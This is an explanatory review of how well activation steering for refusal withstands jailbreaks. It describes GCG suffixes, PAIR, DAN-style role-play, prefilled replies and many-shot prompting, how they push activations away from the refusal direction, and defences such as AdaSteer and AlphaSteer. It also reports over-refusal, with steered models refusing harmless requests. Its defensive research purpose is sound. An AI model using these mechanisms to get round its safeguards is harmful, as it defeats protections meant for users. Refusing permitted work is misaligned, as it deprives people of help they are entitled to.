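# How well activation steering for safety withstands jailbreaks and adversarial prompts

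## What steering adds to a model and what a jailbreak does

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to its internal state while it runs. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged. Researchers use steering to make chat models refuse harmful requests or keep to a value or character trait such as honesty. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model give help it would otherwise refuse. It affects the model's computation through the text, while the steering vector changes that computation directly, so it isn't obvious in advance which will have the larger effect on the reply.

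### Activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, usually of a few thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of modest size. Each layer computes something from the current token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the current token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a person who controls the running model can also add a vector, which later layers will process along with everything else.

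The usual way to find a vector worth adding is to subtract averages. The researcher collects one set of prompts that bring out a behaviour (A) and another set that don't (B), runs both through the model, and records the activation h at a chosen layer and token. Then:

v = (average of h over A) − (average of h over B)

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as grammar or the chat format, mostly cancels. What remains is an estimate of the difference that the behaviour makes, and the name for the procedure is difference of means. At inference, when the model is answering someone, the software replaces h with

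h' = h + λv

which is the form that Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, give. The coefficient λ is the steering strength.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Prompts that the model refuses average (4, 3) and prompts that it answers average (1, −1), so the difference between them is v = (3, 4). A new prompt has the activation (2, 1). Steering with λ = 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 3), close to the average for refused prompts. Steering with λ = 2 moves it to (8, 9), which is far from both averages and may be unlike anything the later layers processed during training. This is why heavy steering tends to damage the text as well as change the behaviour.

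The same strength λ can be a quite different intervention from one paper to another. Zhao and colleagues apply the vector at its raw length, at every layer and every token, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) first scales it to length one.

### The refusal direction

Most work on steering for safety starts from a result by Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, they found a direction in activation space by taking the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this direction made a model refuse harmless requests. Projecting it out, which means subtracting the part of an activation that lies along it, stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. A direction that merely correlated with refusal would not have changed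 behaviour in either case. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* still uses these two operations to check the directions it extracts from the open-weight models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The direction's meaning depends on the prompts used to compute it. A contrast between harmful and harmless instructions mixes whether the model detects harm with whether it refuses. Zhao and colleagues try to separate the two by computing a direction for each. For rejection, they use only harmful requests and subtract the activations for those the model answered from the activations for those it refused. For harmfulness, they compare harmful and harmless requests that the model answered.

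Later work also questions whether a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two such results. One group found families of directions, which it calls concept cones, each able to switch refusal on or off. Another found that harmfulness and refusal are represented at different tokens of the prompt and act as separate mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found that the directions differed. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between more refusal and more needless refusal. For a defender who only wants to add refusal, the choice of direction therefore seems to matter less than these differences would suggest.

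A value or trait vector comes from the same subtraction with different examples, such as replies that show honesty minus replies that don't. Refusal is close to a yes-or-no outcome, often settled in the first few words, while a trait comes in degrees and has to last through a whole reply or conversation. There is usually no single point at which a trait has clearly been defeated, so tests of trait steering need to rate how much of the trait is left, while tests of refusal can count how often the model answers.

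### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

The attacks that researchers use to test defences fall into a few families:

- An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to a human reader, that an automated search finds and the attacker appends to a request. The best-known search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's own gradients as a guide.
- In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), another language model rewrites the request in the light of the target's replies.
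- Role-play templates are ready-made texts that wrap a request in a fiction or give the model a persona.
- A prefilled reply supplies the opening words of the model's own answer, which the model then continues. This works only where the interface lets a user write part of the reply.
- Many-shot prompting fills the context with example dialogues that show the behaviour the attacker wants.

How well any of these attacks works depends heavily on the target model. In *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark of attacks and defences (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), one popular role-play template succeeded on 90% of harmful requests to Vicuna, an open chat model with light safety training, and on none to Llama-2. GCG succeeded on 80% of requests to Vicuna and 3% to Llama-2. A different search method, which starts from a hand-tuned prompt, succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama-2, so the model's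 resistance to the other two attacks did not extend to all attacks.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read replies. With white-box access, the attacker also sees the weights and gradients, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) includes the deployed defence as well. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the steering vector out, which defeats any defence of this type. A white-box test of steering is therefore better understood as a stress test, in which the attacker knows everything, including the vector, but must still use a prompt to get past the defence.

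Attacks also differ in whether they are adaptive, meaning that the attacker chooses or optimises them against the defended model itself. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, report that GCG takes about 20 minutes to produce one test case on a model of seven billion parameters, which makes it tempting to reuse suffixes from an undefended model. Chao and colleagues warn that such transferred attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses both adaptive and non-adaptive attacks, running GCG and PAIR afresh against each defended model but keeping the human-written templates fixed.

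### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a judge scores as answered under a given attack. A lower rate is safer. Some papers instead report its complement, the defence success rate. Both figures depend on the requests, the number of tries and the judge.

Studies often use one of three sets of requests. AdvBench has 520 requests written by a language model. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions, and many studies now use a subset of 50 without the near-duplicates. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images. Of the 510, 410 are reserved for final testing so that nobody tunes a defence on them. StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories. Souly, Lu and colleagues checked that leading models refused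 all of them without a jailbreak and that the answers were factually verifiable.

A jailbreak is more likely to succeed if it can be tried many times. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if one attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 independent attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B with no jailbreak at all. In the main benchmark, none of these succeeded under any of the three judging procedures. When they sampled 100 replies to each request, a language model acting as judge scored at least one reply as a success for half of the requests, though the judge also had 100 chances to err on each request.

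The judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, is the least settled part of jailbreak evaluation. The oldest kind looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any reply without them as a success, which can greatly overstate the success rate. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, the success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching but 2.7% when a language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. Of 50 replies reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English.

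HarmBench uses a classifier, a Llama 2 model of 13 billion parameters fine-tuned to decide whether a reply displays the behaviour in question. StrongREJECT has a language model fill in a rubric:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1, so a reply scores 0 if it refuses or has no usable content. Souly and colleagues compared judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreaks. Keyword matching overstated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking. StrongREJECT's rubric and the HarmBench classifier were both off by about 0.01 on average.

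HarmBench's classifier did less well in other comparisons. Chao and colleagues found that it agreed with experts on 78.3% of 300 examples, compared with 90.7% for Llama-3-70B with a suitable prompt. Its score was lower mainly because it flagged harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports 88.3% agreement for HarmBench's classifier on a different test set, 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 92.3% for a newer judge called JADES, although the team that built JADES also built that test set. A gap of a few points between two defences scored by different judges probably means nothing.

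A strong steering vector can make replies incoherent, which further complicates scoring. A keyword judge will tend to count an incoherent reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, while StrongREJECT will score it near zero. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even when the result is wrong. The same replies could therefore make a steered model look unsafe, safe or somewhere in between, depending on the judge.

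### Why over-refusal belongs beside attack success

The measure is incomplete even with a perfect judge. In a hypothetical example, three systems each receive 100 harmful requests inside jailbreaks and 100 harmless requests.

| System | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a defence | 60 | 3 |
| Program that refuses everything | 0 | 100 |
| Model steered to refuse | 15 | 8 |

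The one-line program has an attack success rate of 0%, against 15% for the steered model, and only the last column shows that the program is useless. The expected failure of steering is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse those too. Raising λ far enough will push a model toward the program's results. This is the main reason for conditional steering, in which the activations of the current input determine whether the vector is added or how strong it is.

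Real systems come closer to that row than one might expect. The Llama-2 model that limited GCG attacks to a 3% success rate in JailbreakBench refused more than 60% of 100 harmless requests on matching topics, while Vicuna refused 9%. The benchmark's maintainers flag any defence that refuses over 90% of these requests. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Self-Defend, a defence that checks a request before the model answers. On Gemma-2-9B, it cut the share of unsafe requests that got through from 11% to zero, but it also fully refused more than half of the safe ones.

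The safe requests in that test came from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a request for a murder plot for a novel. Over-refusal rates depend heavily on which harmless prompts are used. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences that add protective text to the prompt led to refusals on under 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. A low refusal rate on everyday questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer a nurse's question about overdoses.

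### What has to be settled

For steering as a defence, the matter comes down to three questions.

- Does the disposition that the vector adds survive? A model steered to refuse, or to stay honest, may behave well on plain requests and still give way to a suffix, a persona or a long run of examples.
- How does steering compare with defences trained into the weights, among them representation rerouting, which fine-tunes a model so that its activations on harmful text move away from their original values? The comparison is fair only with the same attacks and judge, and at similar rates of over-refusal.
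- Can a prompt bring about countersteering, a shift in the model's activations or output that cancels the vector while the software is still adding it? An ordinary jailbreak might overwhelm a steering vector without any such response to the vector itself, so a high attack success rate does not answer this question.

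## Measurements of what jailbreak prompts do to the refusal direction

Researchers can measure how far a jailbreak moves a model's activations along the refusal direction by recording the activations on a harmful request with and without the jailbreak. Most of these measurements come from unsteered models. They can explain why a steering vector might be too weak or point the wrong way, but they don't test whether a steered model would comply with the harmful request. The main exception is a study of many-shot prompts in which researchers varied the steering strength and the number of examples together.

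### Adversarial suffixes

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) asked why a suffix made for one request often works on another. They used four unsteered chat models. For each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, they generated 100 suffixes with GCG and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model.

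Their main measures all use the refusal direction v. Let a be the activation at the end of the request alone, and a′ the activation at the same point in the chat format with the suffix added. The dot product ⟨a, v⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far a extends along v.

- Refusal connectivity is ⟨a, v⟩, the request's alignment with refusal before any attack.
- Suffix push is ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩, the amount of that alignment that the suffix takes away.
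- Orthogonal shift is the length of whatever change remains between a and a′ after subtracting the part along v.

Ball and colleagues then fitted logistic regressions to predict which pairs would succeed, first with each measure alone and then with all of them together. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds of success when a measure rises by one standard deviation.

| Model | Push alone | Orthogonal shift alone | Push, joint model | Orthogonal shift, joint model |
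|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.59 | 1.44 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.87 | 0.08 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.56 | 2.54 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

A coefficient of 2.59 means that one more standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 13. Push away from refusal predicts success in every model and every regression setup. Orthogonal shift also predicts success when it is the only measure, but most of its effect disappears in the joint regression, and in two models the sign reverses. This is likely because suffixes that move the activation a long way tend to move it both along v and orthogonal to it, which makes orthogonal shift partly a proxy for push.

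Requests with higher refusal connectivity were harder to jailbreak in three of the four models, after controlling for the other measures. This is mildly encouraging for steering, since adding the refusal direction raises refusal connectivity. But the result is a correlation across different requests, and the three measures together explained only 19% of the variance in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 69% in Qwen. The suffixes were also made for other requests on an unsteered model, and an attacker who optimised a suffix against the steered model might find a larger push.

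Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how suffixes have this effect. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A chat model's format places a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply, and the model begins its answer from the information attention has gathered there. In Gemma2-2B, successful GCG suffixes supplied over 1.5 times as much of that information as other kinds of added text, while the harmful instruction's share almost vanished in many layers. This pattern was strongest in the suffixes that worked on the most requests. When the researchers blocked the suffix's information from reaching those fixed tokens, nearly all of the successful attacks failed.

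This fits an earlier observation by Arditi and colleagues. According to the summary in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), they observed that suffixes suppress the refusal direction while redirecting attention in the components that normally contribute to it. A suffix can't remove a steering vector by drawing attention away from the request, because the software adds the vector directly to the activations at the final tokens. But the suffix also affects those activations, and its effect can outweigh the vector's.

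### A worked example of fixed steering

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses whenever its activation has a component of at least 6 along the refusal direction. A real model has no such sharp threshold. A plain harmful request has a component of 10, so the model refuses it. A jailbreak that lowers the component by 7 leaves 3, so the model answers. If steering adds a fixed 5 to the component for every prompt, the jailbroken request rises to 8 and the model refuses it again.

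| Prompt | Component before steering | Component after steering | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 10 | 15 | Refuses |
| Harmful request, jailbreak removes 7 | 3 | 8 | Refuses |
| Harmful request, jailbreak removes 11 | −1 | 4 | Answers |
| Everyday harmless request | 0 | 5 | Answers |
| Harmless request that sounds harmful | 2 | 7 | Refuses |

In general, with a starting component r, a push p, a steering amount s and a threshold t, the steered model refuses when

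r − p + s ≥ t

This model withstands any push up to 4 without steering and up to 9 with it. The defender could stop the stronger jailbreak by raising s to 7, but the everyday harmless request would then have a component of 7, and the model would refuse that too. The strongest push that a fixed vector can withstand therefore depends on how much over-refusal the defender will accept. AdaSteer addresses this problem by varying the strength with the input.

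The sum doesn't include shifts orthogonal to the refusal direction. If a second number measures the activation along one such orthogonal direction, a plain request might be at (10, 0) and a jailbreak might move it to (9, 12). The push against refusal is only 1, so the refusal component is 9, still well above the threshold. Steering raises the first number to 14 but leaves the second at 12. If later layers refuse only when the first number is at least 6 and the second is below 10, the model will answer however strong the steering is.

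Whether this happens in practice depends on what the later layers do with the other directions. Ball and colleagues' regressions suggest that it matters less than the push for transferred suffixes, but it may matter more for jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

### Role-play and rewritten requests

A jailbreak can weaken refusal even when the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction separately while the model was reading the prompt, and found different patterns for three attacks. DAN, a well-known role-play template, lowered the refusal component but left harmfulness intact. PAIR's rewritten requests drove the harmfulness component below zero but activated refusal. CodeAttack, which is based on programming code, lowered both components, leaving its prompts close to harmless ones.

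A refusal vector seems best suited to countering DAN, since it would add back the component that the attack removes. With PAIR, the refusal component is already active, so it is less clear that adding more would help, and a harmfulness vector might work better. CodeAttack is hard for conditional steering in particular, because a prompt whose activations resemble those of harmless prompts will receive little of the vector.

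*HARC* also measured the activations during the reply. Under DAN and PAIR, the harmfulness and refusal components had both recovered by then to about the level of ordinary harmful text, but under CodeAttack they recovered only partly. A defence that checks or steers the activations at every token of the reply may therefore be able to use signals that a check on the prompt alone would miss. The choice of layer also matters, because at some layers the harmfulness and refusal directions merged into a single axis. A defender who took both vectors from one of those layers would be adding nearly the same vector twice.

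### How many directions refusal needs

If refusal depended on several directions, even a strong defence that added only one of them might leave gaps. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many are necessary. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour, so that adding them produces the behaviour and projecting them out stops it. Each direction up to that number should improve control, and any further ones should add little.

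They built sets of one, two, three and five directions for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B by three different mathematical methods. Their score was the share of replies that changed as intended and were still coherent, so a vector that reduced the model to gibberish got no credit. The study compared two kinds of refusal:

- **Safety refusal**, with directions from 200 contrasts between harmful and harmless requests, came out as one-dimensional in both models. A single direction was enough to bring refusal on or to suppress it, and going up to five directions improved little. The different methods also produced distinct directions that worked about equally well, so there is no unique refusal vector that a defender has to find.
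- **General refusal**, where an instruction tells the model to turn down even harmless questions, was not reliably under the control of five directions. In Llama, removing the directions had little effect on refusal. In Qwen it did change the refusals, but it also damaged the text.

One direction thus seems to be enough to make a model refuse harmful requests under ordinary conditions. In the worked example, a defence is more likely to fail because s is too small than because it lacks a second refusal direction. But Wang and colleagues ran no jailbreaks, so they did not test whether one direction is still enough when an attack has moved the activation somewhere unusual.

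To measure how well the vector induced refusal, they added it while the model was responding to 50 harmless questions and counted how often the model refused. A high score shows that the vector can override the model's tendency to help, but in a deployed system the same result would be over-refusal.

In the same study, projecting out the safety directions did little to stop the models from refusing when instructed to refuse everything. Refusal on instruction therefore seems to rely on something else in the model, and it might survive a jailbreak that works mainly by pushing activations away from the safety direction. The study didn't test this, and an instruction to refuse everything isn't a usable defence as it stands.

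### Many-shot prompts

Many-shot prompting became practical when context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study. The models it tested, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, are now several generations old, but later work still builds on the pattern it found. On Claude 2.0, prompts with 5 examples never worked on the tasks tested, while prompts with 256 worked consistently.

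The study measured the log-probability that a model gives to a harmful reply after n examples, averaged over many requests. This followed a power law:

−log P(harmful reply) = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α is the rate at which the model picks up the behaviour from the examples, and K is the floor that the curve approaches. With invented values of C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the typical probability of the harmful reply is 0.7% after 4 examples, 8% after 16, 29% after 64 and 54% after 256. The models' learning from examples on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, followed the same kind of curve. This makes the attack hard to remove, because a defence that stopped the model from learning from its context would also take away a useful ability.

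Anil and colleagues found that safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, raised C but left α roughly unchanged. In the invented example, doubling C means the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. Training on many-shot attacks gave the same pattern. In *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, Anthropic says that fine-tuning merely delayed the jailbreak. Placing a warning before and after the user's text worked better, cutting the success rate from 61% to 2% on one category of requests with 205 examples, although the researchers had not yet measured any harm to ordinary use.

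The conclusion about fine-tuning may have been too pessimistic. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples that mixed ordinary conversations with many-shot attacks ending in an appropriate reply. The slope of the curve flattened, and on some test sets it disappeared. At the longest prompts they tried, 48 examples on most of the sets, the judges found almost no successful jailbreaks, and over-refusal went down. Their training prompts contained up to 65 examples, compared with 10 in the earlier study. They worked within a limit of 8,192 tokens, so the result doesn't cover prompts with hundreds of examples.

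### Steering as a prior, examples as evidence

A steering vector adds the same amount regardless of prompt length, while each additional example in the prompt pushes the model a little further. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) expresses this difference as a formula and tests it on steered models.

They treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that it should answer as a certain persona and that it shouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much better one hypothesis explains the evidence than the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Steering enters through the prior. If the model reads the persona off one direction in its activations, then adding m times that direction shifts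 the log-odds by a constant times m, whatever the prompt contains. The examples enter through the likelihood ratio. Each one favours the persona, but later examples count for less, in line with the power laws in earlier work. The result is

log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, negative when the vector points away from the persona, and N is the number of examples. The researchers estimate four constants from the data: a for the effect of steering, b for the unsteered model's starting log-odds, γ for the weight of the examples, and α for how quickly later examples lose value.

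The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, with the invented values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula reduces to N* = (6 − 2m)².

| Steering strength m | Examples needed, N* | Extra examples compared with no steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0 |
| −1 | 64 | 28 |
| −2 | 100 | 64 |
| −3 | 144 | 108 |

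So 64 extra examples offset a steering strength of −2. The change in behaviour is fairly abrupt. At that strength, the probability that the model adopts the persona rises from 2% after 36 examples to 12% after 64, 50% after 100 and 88% after 144. The defence would therefore appear to work if a defender tested the steered model only on short prompts.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas, three of which (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism) come from the earlier work on many-shot jailbreaking. The models answered yes or no when asked whether they would say a given statement, after 0 to 128 examples and at a range of steering strengths in both directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions at steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98, and its predictions of the crossover point N* correlated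 at 0.97. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and the lowest correlation was 0.91, for Qwen's crossover points.

The crossover figures are more informative because much of the data lies on long plateaus, where the model has fully adopted the persona, and a formula with four adjustable constants can easily match a plateau. The researchers also fitted the constants separately for each model and persona, using averages over 100 sets of examples, so the formula won't predict the response to an individual prompt or an untested persona.

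If the formula holds, steering of a fixed strength can delay a many-shot attack but not prevent it, because enough examples will always outweigh the steering. This is like raising C in the power law without changing α. In practice, the defence would hold if N* exceeded the number of examples that fit in the context window. But the defender can't keep raising the strength. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula worked for strengths between −3 and 3 on three personas and over about half that range on the other two. With much stronger steering, the yes-or-no answers drifted towards chance, even after long runs of examples. Steering may protect larger models even less, as Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after only a few examples.

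By this account, fine-tuning has an advantage over a constant steering vector. It makes each example count for less, which corresponds to the flatter slope that Ackerman and Panickssery obtained, whereas a constant vector changes only the starting point. A conditional vector that grew stronger with the attack might have a similar effect, up to the strength at which steering breaks down.

### The missing test for refusal

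No one appears to have published a test of a refusal vector against long many-shot prompts. Some experiments by Bigelow and colleagues are similar, in that they steered the model away from harmful personas while the examples in the prompt encouraged them. But those experiments used yes-or-no answers about statements, not detailed replies to dangerous requests. The formula's constants and the range in which it works could be quite different for refusal.

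Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering against many-shot jailbreaks, using vectors for the model's recognition of its own text and for the tags that mark who is speaking. The steering failed, but neither vector represents refusal. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) tests a steered defence against jailbreaks that include a few-shot attack, but results with a few examples don't show what happens with a hundred. To settle whether refusal steering withstands many-shot jailbreaks, someone would need to vary the strength of a refusal vector and the number of examples together, and record refusals of harmless requests at each strength.

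## Tests of refusal steering on fixed sets of jailbreaks

The usual way to test refusal steering is to run existing jailbreaks on a model with and without the steering and compare how often it answers. The studies below also measure over-refusal and performance on ordinary tasks. This design can show that a defence works against known attacks, including kinds its designers didn't tune it on, but not that it is safe against an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it.

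Most of these studies report defence success rates. The attack success rates below are 100% minus those figures.

### Why one fixed strength fails

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with the simplest form of refusal steering, which adds the same refusal vector for every prompt. The paper tests three open-weight models on seven kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful requests. It also tests them on the safe prompts in XSTest and on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

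| Model | Average attack success with the vector | XSTest prompts answered, without → with | GSM8K accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 92% → 4% | 81% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 97% → 72% | 96% → 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.6% | 82% → 6% | 79% → 0% |

The steering vector was strong enough to stop nearly every jailbreak. But the steered Llama model also refused almost every harmless question that sounded harmful, and the other two steered models could barely do arithmetic.

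A weaker vector does less damage but stops fewer attacks. Two earlier methods refine the vector to improve this trade-off, but still add it to every prompt. Jailbreak Antidote changes only some of the entries in each activation, and Surgical removes the part of the vector associated with needless refusals. When Zhao and colleagues ran both on Llama-3.1-8B, about a quarter of jailbreaks still succeeded on average, and the model did not fully answer 9% of harmless requests under Jailbreak Antidote and 18% under Surgical. Whenever changing either method's settings improved safety, it also increased over-refusal or made replies worse.

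The alternative is conditional steering. Some conditional methods compute a strength for each prompt on a continuous scale, while others add either the full vector or nothing. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues published an early conditional method based on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into simpler features. The best-known on-off method is CAST (conditional activation steering), which compares a prompt's activations with a stored pattern for harmful requests and steers if the match is close enough.

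### AdaSteer: a strength for each prompt

AdaSteer, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses two measurements of each prompt. Both start from μ, the average activation of harmful requests that the model answered. From there, the rejection direction d_R points towards refused requests and the harmfulness direction d_H towards harmless ones, so despite its name, a higher value along d_H means a safer prompt. For a prompt with activation h, the two positions are

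p_R = (h − μ) · d_R and p_H = (h − μ) · d_H

To find out how much steering each position calls for, the researchers took harmful requests that the model answered and raised the strength until it refused. The lower a request's p_R, the more steering it needed, and the relationship was close to a straight line. They call this the rejection law. They then took harmless requests that the model wrongly refused and measured how much steering towards compliance would make it answer. Their harmfulness law is that prompts with a higher p_H should receive more of this second kind of steering. The two fitted lines are

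λ_r = w_r · p_R + b_r and λ_c = w_c · p_H + b_c

The w and b are constants, which the researchers adjusted further on a validation set. They also capped both strengths, because extreme values make the text fall apart. The steered activation is

h' = h + λ_r · v_R + λ_c · v_H

where v_R is the rejection direction itself and v_H pushes towards compliance. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, over prompts that the unsteered model answered:

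| Prompts | p_R | λ_r | p_H | λ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN jailbreaks | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| GCG jailbreaks | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| Everyday requests (AlpacaEval) | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding (XSTest) | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |

AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and its prompts are steered strongly towards refusal. The first measurement, p_R, isn't enough on its own. In the table, everyday requests lie further from refusal than GCG's suffixes do, so a rule based only on p_R would steer the harmless prompts harder than those attacks. The second measurement separates the harmless prompts from the attacks, and the compliance term then offsets the refusal term for the harmless ones.

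As written, the formula for v_H gives a multiple of the rejection direction. At any one layer, AdaSteer therefore moves an activation only forward or backward along that direction, and the harmfulness measurement affects only how far. It does not undo shifts the jailbreak causes orthogonal to that direction.

The main test used seven kinds of jailbreak, each on 100 requests from AdvBench. Steering cut average attack success from 59% to 8% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 70% to 14% on Gemma-2-9B. With steering, attack success was 8% on Llama-3.1-8B. The share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model failed to answer fully fell from 6% to 2% on Llama and from 14% to 7% on Gemma, but rose from 5% to 9% on Qwen. Removing the compliance term raised this share to 26% on Llama and left protection almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the term helps the model answer harmless requests.

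AdaSteer was weakest against adversarial suffixes. On Gemma-2-9B, the GCG suffix attack succeeded on 10% of requests without AdaSteer and 14% with it. Jailbreak Antidote, which steers with a fixed strength, did better than AdaSteer against GCG on all three models. This fits the table above, where AdaSteer pushes GCG prompts towards refusal no more strongly than harmless ones. When a suffix moves an activation only a short way, AdaSteer seems to make a small correction, which isn't enough for some suffixes.

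### AlphaSteer: a vector that vanishes on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ, which turns each activation into its own steering vector:

h' = h + λΔh

Δh should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues achieve this in two steps.

The first step finds directions that harmless prompts don't use. The researchers collect the activations of about 14,000 harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H_b and compute the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction in activation space, and its eigenvalue measures how far the harmless activations extend along it. Directions with an eigenvalue of zero make up the null space. With these directions as the columns of Û, the matrix

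P = ÛÛᵀ

keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and discards the rest, so PH_b = 0. If Δ has the form Δ̃P, then ΔH_b = Δ̃PH_b = 0 for any choice of Δ̃. Real activations extend at least slightly in almost every direction, so the researchers treat the smallest eigenvalues, typically 60% of them, as if they were zero. This is why the vector on harmless prompts is only close to zero.

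The second step chooses Δ̃ by regression. Let H_m hold the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts and let R be a matrix with r in every column. The regression minimises

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term rewards a matrix that turns harmful activations into the refusal vector, and the second penalises large entries to prevent overfitting. The solution has a closed form, so nobody has to train the model:

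Δ̃ = RH_mᵀPᵀ(PH_mH_mᵀPᵀ + αPPᵀ)⁺

The ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.

An invented case with two-number activations shows what this does. Suppose the harmless training prompts have the activations (2, 0) and (3, 0). They never use the second number, so P keeps that number and sets the first to zero. With a single harmful training prompt at (2, 4) and α = 0, the solution gives

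Δh = (second number of h ÷ 4) × r

| Prompt | Activation | Vector added, at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, like the training prompts | (3, 0) | none |
| Harmful, like the training prompt | (2, 4) | r |
| Harmful but well disguised | (2, 1) | 0.25r |
| Harmless but of an unfamiliar kind | (3, 1) | 0.25r |

The method therefore depends on how well the null space separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. A jailbreak can weaken the steering by making a harmful request look like the harmless training data, and the method can also steer unusual harmless prompts unnecessarily.

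The second risk looks modest in the tests. When Sheng and colleagues removed all mathematics from the harmless training data, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 84% and Qwen2.5-7B's dropped from 95% to 91%. With the full training data, steering reduced the share of safe XSTest prompts that the models answered by 1 to 3 percentage points. Replacing the regression with a small neural network, which is a more flexible mapping, lowered the steered Llama's share from 91% to 64% and raised average protection by under 2 points.

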